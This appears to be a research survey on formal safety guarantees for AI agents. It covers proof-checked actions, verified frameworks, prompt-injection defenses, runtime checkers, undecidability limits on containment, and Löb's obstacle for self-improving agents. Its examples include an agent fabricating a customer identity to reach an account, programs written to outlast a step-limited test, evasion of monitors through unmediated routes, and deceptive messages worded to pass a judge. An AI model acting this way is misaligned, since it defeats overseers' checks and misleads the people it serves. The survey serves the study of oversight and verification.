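The records may change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore runs its own control step between the agent's calls. This step keeps the rules satisfied or ends the contract, for example with a refund after 30 days. Each proof must allow for a stated number of these steps and expires after that.

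### From correct records to a safe trip

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The theorem has four conditions:

- The proof checker is sound.
- The tool models include everything that can happen to the records while a tool runs.
- The control step starts the contract in a state that obeys the rules, and never breaks them afterwards.
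- The Airlock runs as specified.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the water tank. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the rules, and every control step and every approved call leaves it in a state that still does.

The condition on the control step can be hard to meet. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that anyone who writes permission rules for a self-driving car has to foresee every situation in which braking or steering could lead to a crash, whereas a contract only has to state what must hold. But a contract with the single rule "no crash" fails the condition, because a car one meter from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't crashed yet and no control step can prevent the crash. The contract needs a stronger rule, such as "the car can always stop in time", and somebody has to work out what that means for a real car. Budgets are easier because the control step can stop spending.

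The theorem concerns the records, while the family cares about its money and its passport. Fidelity and adequacy connect the two. Write $\rho(w,s)$ if the records $s$ correctly describe the world $w$. Fidelity requires this to remain true while the tools run and the world changes. Adequacy requires that

$$\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(w).$$

For the budget, let $a(w)$ be the amount that sellers have charged and $b(s)$ the recorded commitments. The records are faithful if $a(w) \le b(s)$. The contract ensures that $b(s) \le 2{,}000$, so $a(w) \le 2{,}000$, and adequacy follows by arithmetic. Fidelity is harder to establish. The payment tool must record each commitment before sending the instruction, nobody else may use the payment credentials, and the payment company must refuse charges above the recorded limit. If a hotel can add a 50-euro tax to the card later, the family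 may pay more than 2,000 euros even if every proof is correct.

It also matters whether a record describes a past event or a current state. If the hotel cancels on Wednesday, "the hotel confirmed on Tuesday" remains true, but "the family has a room" does not. The first record is easier to keep true but protects the family less.

Adequacy can fail too. In the example, the agency earns its fee once each of the three nights has a confirmed booking and the consulate has granted the visa. Hotels in three different cities would satisfy these conditions. A hotel might also write its description to win a high rating from the expert. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could look for useless trips that satisfy the contract and show them to the parties before they sign. They do not measure whether agents can find the proofs in time and still get useful work done, leaving that to later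 work.

### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney verify the *framework*, the ordinary software that turns an AI model's output into actions, instead of asking the agent for proofs. Their proof represents the AI model as an empty procedure that may return any action from a fixed set of types. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, must confirm that the framework obeys a policy for every action the procedure could return.

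The proof uses a simple, abstract description of the framework and a detailed one that is closer to the program. It first shows that the abstract framework produces only effects that obey the policy, whatever actions it receives. It then shows that every step of the detailed framework matches a step of the abstract one, with the same action and a corresponding effect. It also shows that the detailed effect obeys the policy whenever the corresponding abstract effect does. Any run of the detailed framework, with any AI model, can therefore be matched step by step to a run of the abstract framework on the same actions. Every effect in the abstract run obeys the policy, so every effect in the detailed run does too.

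Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. Their version accepts four types of action and enforces three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. An action that would break a rule has no effect. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run, and Dafny checked each path through the program in under three seconds. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, the language PocketFlow uses.

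Software can immediately check whether an action follows these three rules, so the agent never has to prove anything. But the rules are fairly crude. If the approved list includes an email tool, the agent can send any file in its workspace to anyone. The Airlock could enforce a much more detailed rule about emails, but then the agent would have to find a proof for each email.

The guarantee also requires complete mediation, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through calls that are checked. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. Ciliberto and colleagues make a similar assumption and consider what happens if the agent has another route. If the agent uses that route to change the world while the records stay the same, fidelity fails. If it changes the records in a way the tool models exclude, proofs based on those models no longer apply. Developers could widen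 the models to include everything the agent might do by the other route, but if the agent could break a rule that way during every call, no call would have a valid proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore recommend running the agent in a sandbox with no network connection except, if the contract allows it, to the company that hosts its AI model. That company would still receive everything the agent sends it. Moon and Varshney also want a sandbox beneath the verified framework, to limit the damage from faults in Python or the operating system. Experts audit such sandboxes but generally don't prove them correct. Many run on Linux, and a serious flaw in its kernel, the core of the operating system, recently came to light after nearly a decade.

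### Systems that enforce rules

Other systems check actions against rules without requiring a proof from the agent. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection by dividing the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but cannot use tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the plan records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call against a policy before making it.

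Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to an address in a colleague's email. An attacker's email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. It could still supply a false address. The software records that the address came from an email, so a policy can forbid sending a confidential report there.

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in which attackers try to mislead agents. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks, and agents using it complete tasks about as well as they do without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds a somewhat larger but still modest loss of usefulness.

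AgentSpec lets developers write rules that block, log or redirect an agent's actions, and checking a rule takes milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues report that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. It also eliminated all hazardous actions by agents in physical settings and achieved full compliance in driving tests. VeriGuard, from Google, generates a policy as code and proves that the code meets a specification before using it to screen the agent's actions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that VeriGuard reduces the success rate of attacks to nearly zero without much loss in completed tasks.

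Except for VeriGuard's proof about its policy code, these results come from tests. Even a perfectly enforced rule can permit something harmful. For example, a limit of 1,000 euros per payment allows three payments of 900 euros, which together exceed the family's budget. The travel contract avoids this because its records include the running total.

### Three checks at three different times

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no check at a single stage is enough, because some of the necessary information becomes available only later. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. A check of the plan can catch a visit during rest hours. A second check, using sensor data from the building, can detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. A third, while the robot is moving, can stop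 it when a resident steps into the corridor.

They propose a separate layer for each check, with an estimated probability that it does its job. Let these probabilities be $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The chance that at least one layer fails is no greater than the sum of the three failure chances, so

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2.$$

If each layer works 99% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the failures are related.

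The argument about timing is convincing for a robot, but it doesn't require three separate programs. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could contain all three stages, though they want each stage certified independently. The probabilities are harder to obtain, because the same instruction can lead to different plans, each step depends on the steps before it, and developers would have to repeat the measurements whenever they changed the language model. Estimating them reliably is still an open problem.

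### Does blocking unsafe steps make the whole task safe?

Dantas and colleagues conclude that runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, is the most mature way to enforce safety. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also find that no existing approach meets all five of their criteria: soundness, completeness, scalability, formal rules that keep their intended meaning, and agents that remain useful.

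*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, served simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agents had to verify each customer's identity, get explicit approval for irreversible transactions and avoid making up data. The experiment compared agents that acted directly with two designs that added planning and a checker. In one of these, the checker also had the company's rules. Each combination of model and design ran each of the 165 tasks three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

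The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks successfully and without a violation. The table compares agents without a checker to agents whose checker had the rules.

| Model and setting | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
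| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the table, safe success was just as rare without the checker, and adding the checker didn't reduce it in any setting. This doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement reduces the rate of safe success because blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. Among the runs with a checker, 21.3% succeeded when there were no rejections or software errors, and 18.7% succeeded when there were rejections but no software errors, so blocking made little difference to agents that already failed most of their tasks. The designs with a checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

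Many of the violations involved made-up identities. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The database gave the agent access to an account, and the run counted as a success. This agent had no checker, so it didn't make up the identity to get around a block.

The checker also missed many unsafe actions. It was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, and it did not prove that actions were safe. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the agent carried out the third anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs, and only one of those succeeded. Nearly all the unsafe successes in the runs with a checker must therefore have involved actions that the checker approved. The experiment provides evidence about weak agents with an unreliable checker, and much less about what a sound checker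 would do. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because it comes from a single study.

Sah and colleagues propose software that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier lookup. This would probably stop many of the violations, but it wouldn't help the agent serve a customer who refuses to be identified. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless", so researchers should measure how many valid actions a verifier allows as well as how many bad ones it stops. The Airlock theorem likewise doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its task, because an agent that never finds a proof waits until the contract expires.

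Blocking may work better if the agent gets an acceptable alternative. Agent-C, another system in the survey, intervenes while the language model is writing a tool call, so that the call follows the rules. On simulated retail and airline tasks, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Harms that the interface cannot detect

None of these designs can rule out deception in text. Suppose the travel agent could also write to the family. A proof could show that a message goes to the right address, but the agent could still falsely claim that every cheaper hotel was full. If the parties appointed an expert to judge each message, the guarantee would be only that the expert approved it, and the agent could word the message to win that approval. Moon and Varshney leave such harms to methods that examine what the model writes.

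A contract may also protect the people who signed it at the expense of others. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that reliable commitments can help people coordinate in harmful ways or make their threats more credible. For example, two companies could use an Airlock to enforce a secret agreement to keep prices high, and the theorem would ensure that neither company's agent broke it.

The Airlock's theorem covers one agent under one contract, but harm can also come from several agents acting together. Bensalem and colleagues note that agents can mislead each other through messages that contain no openly malicious instruction. Even honest agents can cause harm. If a thousand agents are each allowed to buy ten boxes of a scarce medicine, pharmacies can run out even though every purchase comes with a valid proof.

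## Do the impossibility theorems rule out safety guarantees?

Many agents write and run programs, so a gatekeeper may have to judge code as well as single actions. Ideally, it could read any program and determine whether running it is safe, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no checker can answer such questions for every program. These theorems limit what a checker can achieve, but they do not show that guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI is impossible, although some researchers conclude that it is.

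### Why no program can predict every other program

The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that counts down from 100 to 0 stops, but one that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 until the number is negative runs forever if it has unlimited memory.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program $H(p,x)$ always correctly predicted whether program $p$ stops on input $x$. Someone could then write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program $p$ and runs $H(p,p)$. If $H$ predicts that $p$ stops when given its own code, $G$ loops forever. Otherwise, $G$ stops. When $G$ is given its own code, it therefore loops if $H$ predicts that it stops, and stops if $H$ predicts that it loops. $H$ is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

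Half of the halting problem is still solvable, because one can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But a program that is still running after a billion steps may stop on the next one, and no other method can identify every program that runs forever. If such a method existed, one could apply it while running the program, and one of the two would always reveal whether the program stops, which would solve the whole halting problem.

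In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs do, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever prints the letter X. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. It describes a program that first runs another program $T$ on an input $I$, in isolation, and then harms people. This program does harm exactly when $T$ stops on $I$, so a checker that could always tell whether a program will do harm would solve the halting problem.

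"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies impossibility results about programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. It concludes that total containment is impossible in principle.

### Which rules a checker can confirm

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks what a gatekeeper can still establish about programs submitted by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it with no time limit, but must support each verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately.

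| Rule | Does every violation have a certificate? | Does every compliant program have a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Responsiveness: eventually answer every customer | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and check. But no system of checkable certificates covers every compliant program. Let $M$ be a program that may or may not stop. A program that runs $M$ and then opens the safe is compliant exactly when $M$ runs forever, so certificates for all compliant programs would also identify every program that runs forever, which is impossible.

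Some breaches of confidentiality are easy to confirm, such as when the two memos lead to reports with different first words. But suppose a program publishes "done" at once if it receives the first memo, and runs $M$ before publishing "done" if it receives the second. The program breaks the rule exactly when $M$ runs forever, because the second report then stays empty. An observer cannot confirm this by waiting, since the report may only be late. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because a program that runs $M$ and then publishes its memo is compliant exactly when $M$ runs forever.

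One program runs $M$ before answering anyone, so it breaks the responsiveness rule exactly when $M$ runs forever. Another program answers customer number $n$ unless $M$ stops within $n$ steps, so it follows the rule exactly when $M$ runs forever.

Pérez-Acle proves that, for rules about visible behavior, certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if a finite record of events settles each case. Such a record can show that a program has opened the safe, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends rules that a program can satisfy by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

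Even a short, clear program can defeat the gatekeeper. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. *Goldbach's conjecture*, an open problem in number theory, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass any practical test, but a sound gatekeeper cannot certify it unless someone proves the conjecture.

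Another program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules are sound, no such certificate exists, because it would certify a program that opens the safe. The search therefore never ends and the program is safe, but the rules cannot certify it. A longer set of rules might certify this program, but would then fail to certify another one built in the same way. Pérez-Acle shows that the uncertified program need only be slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates.

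People who trust the rules can follow this argument and see that the program is safe. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result about AI systems that judge whether programs reach harmful states. If such a system is accurate and trusted in these judgments, it cannot be a human-level reasoner as the paper defines one.

### What a time limit changes

If a program may run for at most $T$ steps, the gatekeeper can run it for $T$ steps in a sandbox and see whether it opens the safe. If the number of customers is also limited, all three rules become decidable. Ideally, the gatekeeper could get the answer faster by reading the code.

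Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this correctly for every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program opens the safe, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. A verdict reached early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong, so a checker that is always right must take $T$ steps on this program, up to a constant factor. In a demonstration with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, the checker that simulated the program for the full limit was always right about the program built to defeat it. The other seven, including one that simulated half the limit, were always wrong.

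For the same reason, it hardly helps that real computers are finite. For some programs with $m$ bits of memory, an always-correct checker needs on the order of $2^m$ steps, and it needs more memory than the programs it checks. A checker that may leave some programs undecided can be much faster.

### How often random programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within the first few steps. Among the longest unsafe programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

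Running the confidentiality test for longer did not fix one kind of error. The test compares what a program has published by the cutoff in each of two runs. Even with a cutoff of 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs of a given length. These programs publish the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so their outputs at the cutoff never match.

The results suggest that difficult cases are rare among random programs, but an agent doesn't write programs at random. To get past a test of 1,024 steps, it can write a program that counts down from 1,000 before opening the safe. On Pérez-Acle's simulated machine, this program opens the safe at step 2,003.

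### Does self-improvement make certification impossible?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much broader claim that only AI whose behavior has stopped changing can receive a lasting safety certification. The part about fixed systems restates Rice's theorem and two other known results. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements without a proof. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure.

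Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that the impossibility results still apply when AI is restricted to finite computers, since no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite computers. He accepts that an exhaustive search could determine safety for any particular computer, though perhaps very slowly. But a company needs a guarantee only for the computers its agent can use, and some properties have a short proof that covers computers of every size.

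The newer part concerns systems that rewrite themselves, modeled as a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of this kind, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe, as the current one. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that this is Rice's theorem applied to a different property, then concludes that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be.

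The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers no input except possibly 0. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The original question was undecidable only because it required determining whether the current version is safe, which is already known in the conclusion.

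The conclusion is correct under other rules. Suppose the current version replies "yes" to the input $n$ if $M$ stops within $n$ steps, and "no" otherwise. It answers every input, so it is safe. Suppose also that the next version answers its users only after it finds an input to which the current version replies "yes". It then answers them only if $M$ stops. Whether safety can last therefore depends on which changes the system may make. The water tank's controller could rewrite itself every day without the tank ever overflowing, as long as the guard stayed the same. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the changes avoids the theorem, though this limits self-improvement somewhat. An agent that has to prove its own successors safe faces a separate obstacle, Löb's theorem.

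Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a changing system can fool any verifier that judges only by behavior on a finite set of inputs. This result holds for tests, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time. The tank proof is a counterexample, because it covers infinitely many possible runs without observing any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an overseer must be as capable as the agent it checks. But if the agent must supply a proof, the overseer only has to confirm that each step is valid.

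### Accepting only programs that come with proofs

All these theorems concern a checker that must give the right answer for every program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research center on existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Kang and Kim likewise point out that undecidability does not prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which casts doubt on whether anyone can contain powerful AI, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' argument works "only for arbitrary programs".

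One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. They mention about 40 very simple machines, each with five internal states, that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method works for machines of every size.

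Designers can accept only programs that come with a proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that any practical checker will have some error rate, however small, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will ever approve a harmful program. A sound checker errs only by rejecting safe programs.

Pérez-Acle proves exactly when a gatekeeper can do its job this way. Let $P$ be the set of programs that comply with the rule, and let $O$ be the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The set $A$ that it actually admits must satisfy

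$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

so it includes everything in $O$ and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict is possible exactly when some such $A$ is decidable. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough that every program in $A$ has a certificate. For example, $O$ might contain only programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognize these by their form, so it can let $A = O$. If $O$ contains every program that never opens the safe, no suitable $A$ exists.

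Some existing software works this way. The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs, known as eBPF programs, only if its verifier can prove them safe. However, simple criteria can reject many safe models. Pérez-Acle examined all possible models of a certain kind with three to five states, and tested a rule that admits only those with no forbidden operations. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

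Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used for train scheduling. They say a superintelligent machine would have to be written in a general programming language and take in the state of the world to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, but warns that its effects might still be hard to predict in practice.

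CSER's reply is weaker for agents that constantly write and run new code. But a gatekeeper can require a proof for each new program without limiting the language it is written in. It can also ignore the agent's code and check only what the agent requests. The tank's guard works even if the controller runs arbitrary programs, because the guard only has to add two numbers. Input from the outside world is a more serious problem, but the difficulty is in building an accurate world model.

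### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from proven components and operations, and ensuring that the system always stops. A standard neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and a program could in principle try every one, using a *judge function* to determine whether each output is acceptable for its input.

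Since $2^L$ is usually far too many, Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge function on each output as it appears. If the judge function rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the function accepts. The system's output then always passes the judge function, whatever the network does, though the default may be useless. They assume that a suitable judge function already exists.

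Agents complicate the plan because they run a network in a loop that may never end, in which case the judge may never receive a final output. One remedy is a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. Another is to give the agent a utility of

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t},$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and the second term is a cost that grows with time $t$. If rewards are limited, the cost eventually exceeds any of them. The counter works whatever the agent wants, whereas the growing cost gives the agent a reason to stop only if it really maximizes this utility, and a trained network may not.

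Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes safety decidable, but doesn't make it quick to decide or guarantee that the agent is safe. They give $2^{80}$ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer performing a billion steps per second would need about 38 million years to reach it. An agent can also do harm before it halts, for example by making a ruinous payment in its first second.

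The input length must also be fixed. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes any whole number $n$ and outputs 1 if $M$ stops within $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but whether it ever outputs 1 depends on whether $M$ stops, so that question is still undecidable in general.

### Do useful agents have proofs?

A sound checker for a rule like "never open the safe" must reject infinitely many safe programs. People may later find proofs for some of them. Kang and Kim note that others can't be proved safe from the checker's axioms, and stronger axioms would still leave some unprovable. Nayebi's theorem about inspecting an agent after tampering also concerns arbitrary programs and has the same limitation.

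None of these theorems shows that the programs people need lack proofs. Engineers usually have a reason to think a program will work when they write it, and they can often turn that reason into a proof. Pérez-Acle tried sound methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language. Excluding programs whose correct classification was unknown, the methods settled 98.2% of cases for safety but only 42.6% for confidentiality. We can learn little about useful software from such tiny programs, but the results suggest that the success rate depends heavily on the rule being checked.

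A proof about a trained network may exist but take too much computation to find. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results on this problem. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type. For a simplified class of transformers, the design behind most language models, it is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning the hardest cases can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These results also concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that restricted systems may be easier to verify.

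Whether an advanced agent can be useful while doing only what it can prove safe is therefore an empirical question. Researchers could answer it by taking tasks that people want done, requiring a proof for every program or action, and measuring how many tasks the agent still completes. Yao's 95% success rate is this kind of measurement for small programs with a given specification.

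## Can an agent prove that the agents it builds will be safe?

An agent that writes code may rewrite its own code or build other agents. A safety proof about the original agent doesn't cover its successors, so the guarantee lasts only if each successor has its own proof. One plan is to have the agent find that proof before it hands over control. This works for some properties, but Löb's theorem (1955) is an obstacle when the agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is trustworthy.

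### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and a utility function. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

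$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the current program}).$$

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, if a rewrite takes a second to install and makes part of the proof search twice as fast, a machine that will run for years may be able to prove that the switch is worthwhile without calculating how much reward it will earn.

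The machine can accept the first improvement it proves, because the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better one. A machine that keeps its current program also keeps searching, so the value of keeping that program already includes the value of anything the search would find later. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the utility function and the axioms, which the theorem assumes to be consistent.

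Consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that pressing a lever brings a reward, but someone has disconnected the lever, the machine may prove that a worthless rewrite is useful. The proof also covers only what the utility function values. If a safety check takes time and the utility function gives the check no weight, a rewrite that deletes the check passes.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle that prevents the machine from proving the benefit of many harmless changes, possibly including a slight adjustment to its proof searcher.

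### What a formal system can prove about its own proofs

Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Because numbers can encode proofs, $T$ can express the claim "$T$ proves $P$" as a statement about numbers, written $\Box P$. Anyone who trusts $T$ accepts that if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true, or $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Martin Löb showed that $T$ itself can prove this only for statements it can already prove:

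$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves".

The argument uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself. Within $T$, $L$ is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$", or $\Box L \rightarrow P$. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. It can then reason as follows:

1. If $T$ proves $L$, it also proves the equivalent statement $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
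2. If $T$ proves $L$, it can also confirm that proof, so it proves $\Box L$.
3. Combining these, if $T$ proves $L$, it proves $P$. In symbols, $\Box L \rightarrow \Box P$.
4. By assumption $\Box P \rightarrow P$, so $\Box L \rightarrow P$.
5. The last formula is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$. It therefore proves $\Box L$ as well, and step 4 gives $P$.

If $P$ is the statement $0 = 1$, then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that $T$ is consistent. So if $T$ proved its own consistency, it would also prove $0 = 1$, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

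### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Suppose agent A acts only if $T$ proves that the action is safe. It wants to build agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same $T$. By reading B's code, A can prove that

$$\text{B does } a \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(a).$$

To approve B, it needs to prove that

$$\text{B does } a \;\rightarrow\; \text{Safe}(a).$$

The missing step is $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

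That would be enough if A could check all of B's actions in advance, but people build a more capable successor so that it can find actions its predecessor would not. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about such a system without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Observers who understood how it searched through possible games had good reason to believe it was trying to win, even though they could not predict its moves.

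Agent A therefore needs the missing step for all actions at once. But $T$ can prove that general statement only if it can prove every action safe, including poisoning a reservoir. If $T$ also proves that poisoning a reservoir is unsafe, then $T$ is inconsistent. B may be safe, and people who trust $T$ can see why, but A cannot prove it this way.

### Trust that runs out

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Start with a formal system $T_0$, and build each $T_{k+1}$ by adding to $T_k$ the axiom "if $T_k$ proves $P$, then $P$" for every statement $P$. An agent that uses $T_3$ can then trust proofs in $T_2$, so it can approve a successor that uses $T_2$. That successor can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. The agent that uses $T_0$ can't approve any further successor in this way.

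An agent that started with $T_{1000}$ and replaced itself every day would run out of approvable successors within three years. Each new version would also accept fewer proofs than the one before, even though the upgrades were meant to make the agent more capable.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) showed in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* that the principle "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" can work in practical software. They implemented it in the proof assistant HOL4, but had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists.

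If an agent trusted its own proof system outright, accepting within that system that any statement it can prove is true, then by Löb's theorem the system would prove every statement, true or false. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a related failure called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and may wait if it can prove that a later version will press it. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. If it trusts that proof, the button gets pressed either way, so it can wait today. The same reasoning works every day, so the agent never presses the button.

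### Beliefs instead of proofs

One response is to give up certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth.

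Tarski's theorem relies on a version of the sentence "this sentence is false". The counterpart of that sentence here is a sentence $G$ that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below one-half. A reasoner that gave $G$ a probability of 0.4, and knew this was below one-half, would be certain of $G$ and so have to give it a probability of 1. A reasoner that gave $G$ a probability of 0.6, and knew this was above one-half, would have to give it a probability of 0. The consistent answer is exactly 0.5, with the reasoner unsure whether its own probability is slightly below that. Christiano and co-authors proved that probabilities of this kind exist for the whole language, but did not show how to compute them.

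This helps a reasoner describe its own beliefs, but it doesn't determine which successors an agent should build. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares addressed that question in a 2015 report, which aimed to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). One component of their agent suggests an action with a proof, and another checks the proof, much as in the Gödel machine. According to the post *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the report uses a descending chain of formal systems, each able to prove the next one consistent. The report clarified what an agent has to establish about a successor it cannot predict, but the agent's trust in that successor still depended on a stronger formal system.

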